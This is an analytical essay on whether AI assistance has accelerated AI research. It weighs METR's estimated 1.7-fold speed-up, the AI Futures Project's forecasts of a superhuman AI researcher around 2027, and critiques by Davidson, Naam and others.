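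Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR suggests part of the contrast comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account, because a company without a long delay in pretraining would have no backlog to release, and its curve should bend less.

Only the changes within each curve are useful here. The levels of the two curves are not comparable because the companies measured loss on different data and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would have lower perplexity per token even if they predicted whole documents equally well.

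Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, which bears more directly on RSI. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

If these overestimates have grown over time, efficiency has been rising faster than outsiders calculated, and the returns to research may be higher too. If they were off by the same proportion every year, the growth rate would be unchanged. Kaplan's statement is therefore a reason to take the higher estimates of efficiency growth more seriously, but it isn't enough to calculate a new one.

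It also changes Cotra's calculation, because the more of past progress came from algorithms, the less AI help is needed to explain the doubling. If algorithms supplied half of it, algorithmic progress must triple its pace to double the total rate, which takes nine times the labour. If they supplied 80 per cent, algorithmic progress need only be 2.25 times as fast, which takes about five times the labour.

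Algorithms that dominate while compute is growing might help less when compute is fixed, since many of them help only in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the size of this problem depends on how companies measure progress. Suppose a method is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large. A comparison across many years would mix the method's value with the effect of that growth in scale. Davidson guesses that companies make comparisons every few months, when scale has changed little, so most of the gain they measure would remain if compute were fixed.

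That is a guess about practices inside the companies, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His post is a reason to raise estimates of the returns to research, but a shortage of experiments could still hold the loop back.

### From a measured speed-up to a forecast

The AI Futures Project based the boldest forecast on this evidence. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026 by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, barely changed the group's forecasts. Their preferred method started with the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers and subtracted 1, so that no speedup counts as zero. They then estimated how quickly the result doubles and extended the trend to the point where AI could replace the engineers.

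Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was much faster than they had expected. They translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Raising 2 to the power 0.8, which credits AI with 80 per cent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, gives the same number. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4 per cent.

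They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
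| Extend the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The last row depends most on METR's guess about what caused the speed-up. The group's model includes many possible values for the strength of the feedback, and the filter discards those that would not have produced a 1.7-fold speed-up by now. If reinforcement learning or hiring produced part of that speed-up, the filter keeps the wrong simulations. The forecast also moves later when the authors add their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the speed-up grew more slowly from May to November than in most of the simulations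 that passed the first filter.

The other rows are less sensitive to the feedback loop. The straight-line forecast assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027, because recent progress has been fast. A reader can therefore reject self-sustaining acceleration and still accept the 2027 forecast. A reader who rejects both has to dispute either the recent pace or the assumption that benchmark progress carries over to research.

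Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees a strong case that AI will automate research sooner than he had thought, but only a moderate one that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed compute. He finds that better models produced much more research labour than he expected from the rise in benchmark scores, but he raises his estimate of how much extra labour adds to total research effort only slightly. The doubling counts against the view that labour barely helps without more compute, but it can't rule out a bottleneck at several times today's pace.

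Finally, he also raises his estimate of the returns to research a little. He points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress should conclude that research yields more progress than expected, unless hiring or the growth of experimental compute also sped up. A sceptic who lowers one factor in the loop gain may therefore have to raise another. He finds the evidence for accelerating progress real but far from overwhelming, and is less confident than the AI Futures Project.

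In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) rejects conclusions about research drawn from benchmarks. He compares forecasts of the length of task AI can complete with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths that ECI scores imply are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the AI Futures Project's older *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

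The forecasts could still be right about the trend despite a large gap. If both lengths doubled every 131 days, the rate in Tadepalli's data, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 22 months. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, so the gap is widening. If that continues, each additional ECI point adds less to research than the forecasters assume, which lowers the elasticity of research effort to capability. But four months of data from one company is a very short record, so any conclusion from it is tentative.

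OpenAI's figures raise another doubt about METR's conclusion. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI help had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a large effect at OpenAI too, unless the two companies use AI very differently.

A flat number of experiments could mean that a shortage of compute is limiting what extra AI labour can add, which would weaken the link from AI labour to research effort. It could also mean that researchers now choose better experiments, as the results of *TasteVal* would suggest, and learn more from each one, which would strengthen that link. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how much its models improved per experiment before and after July.
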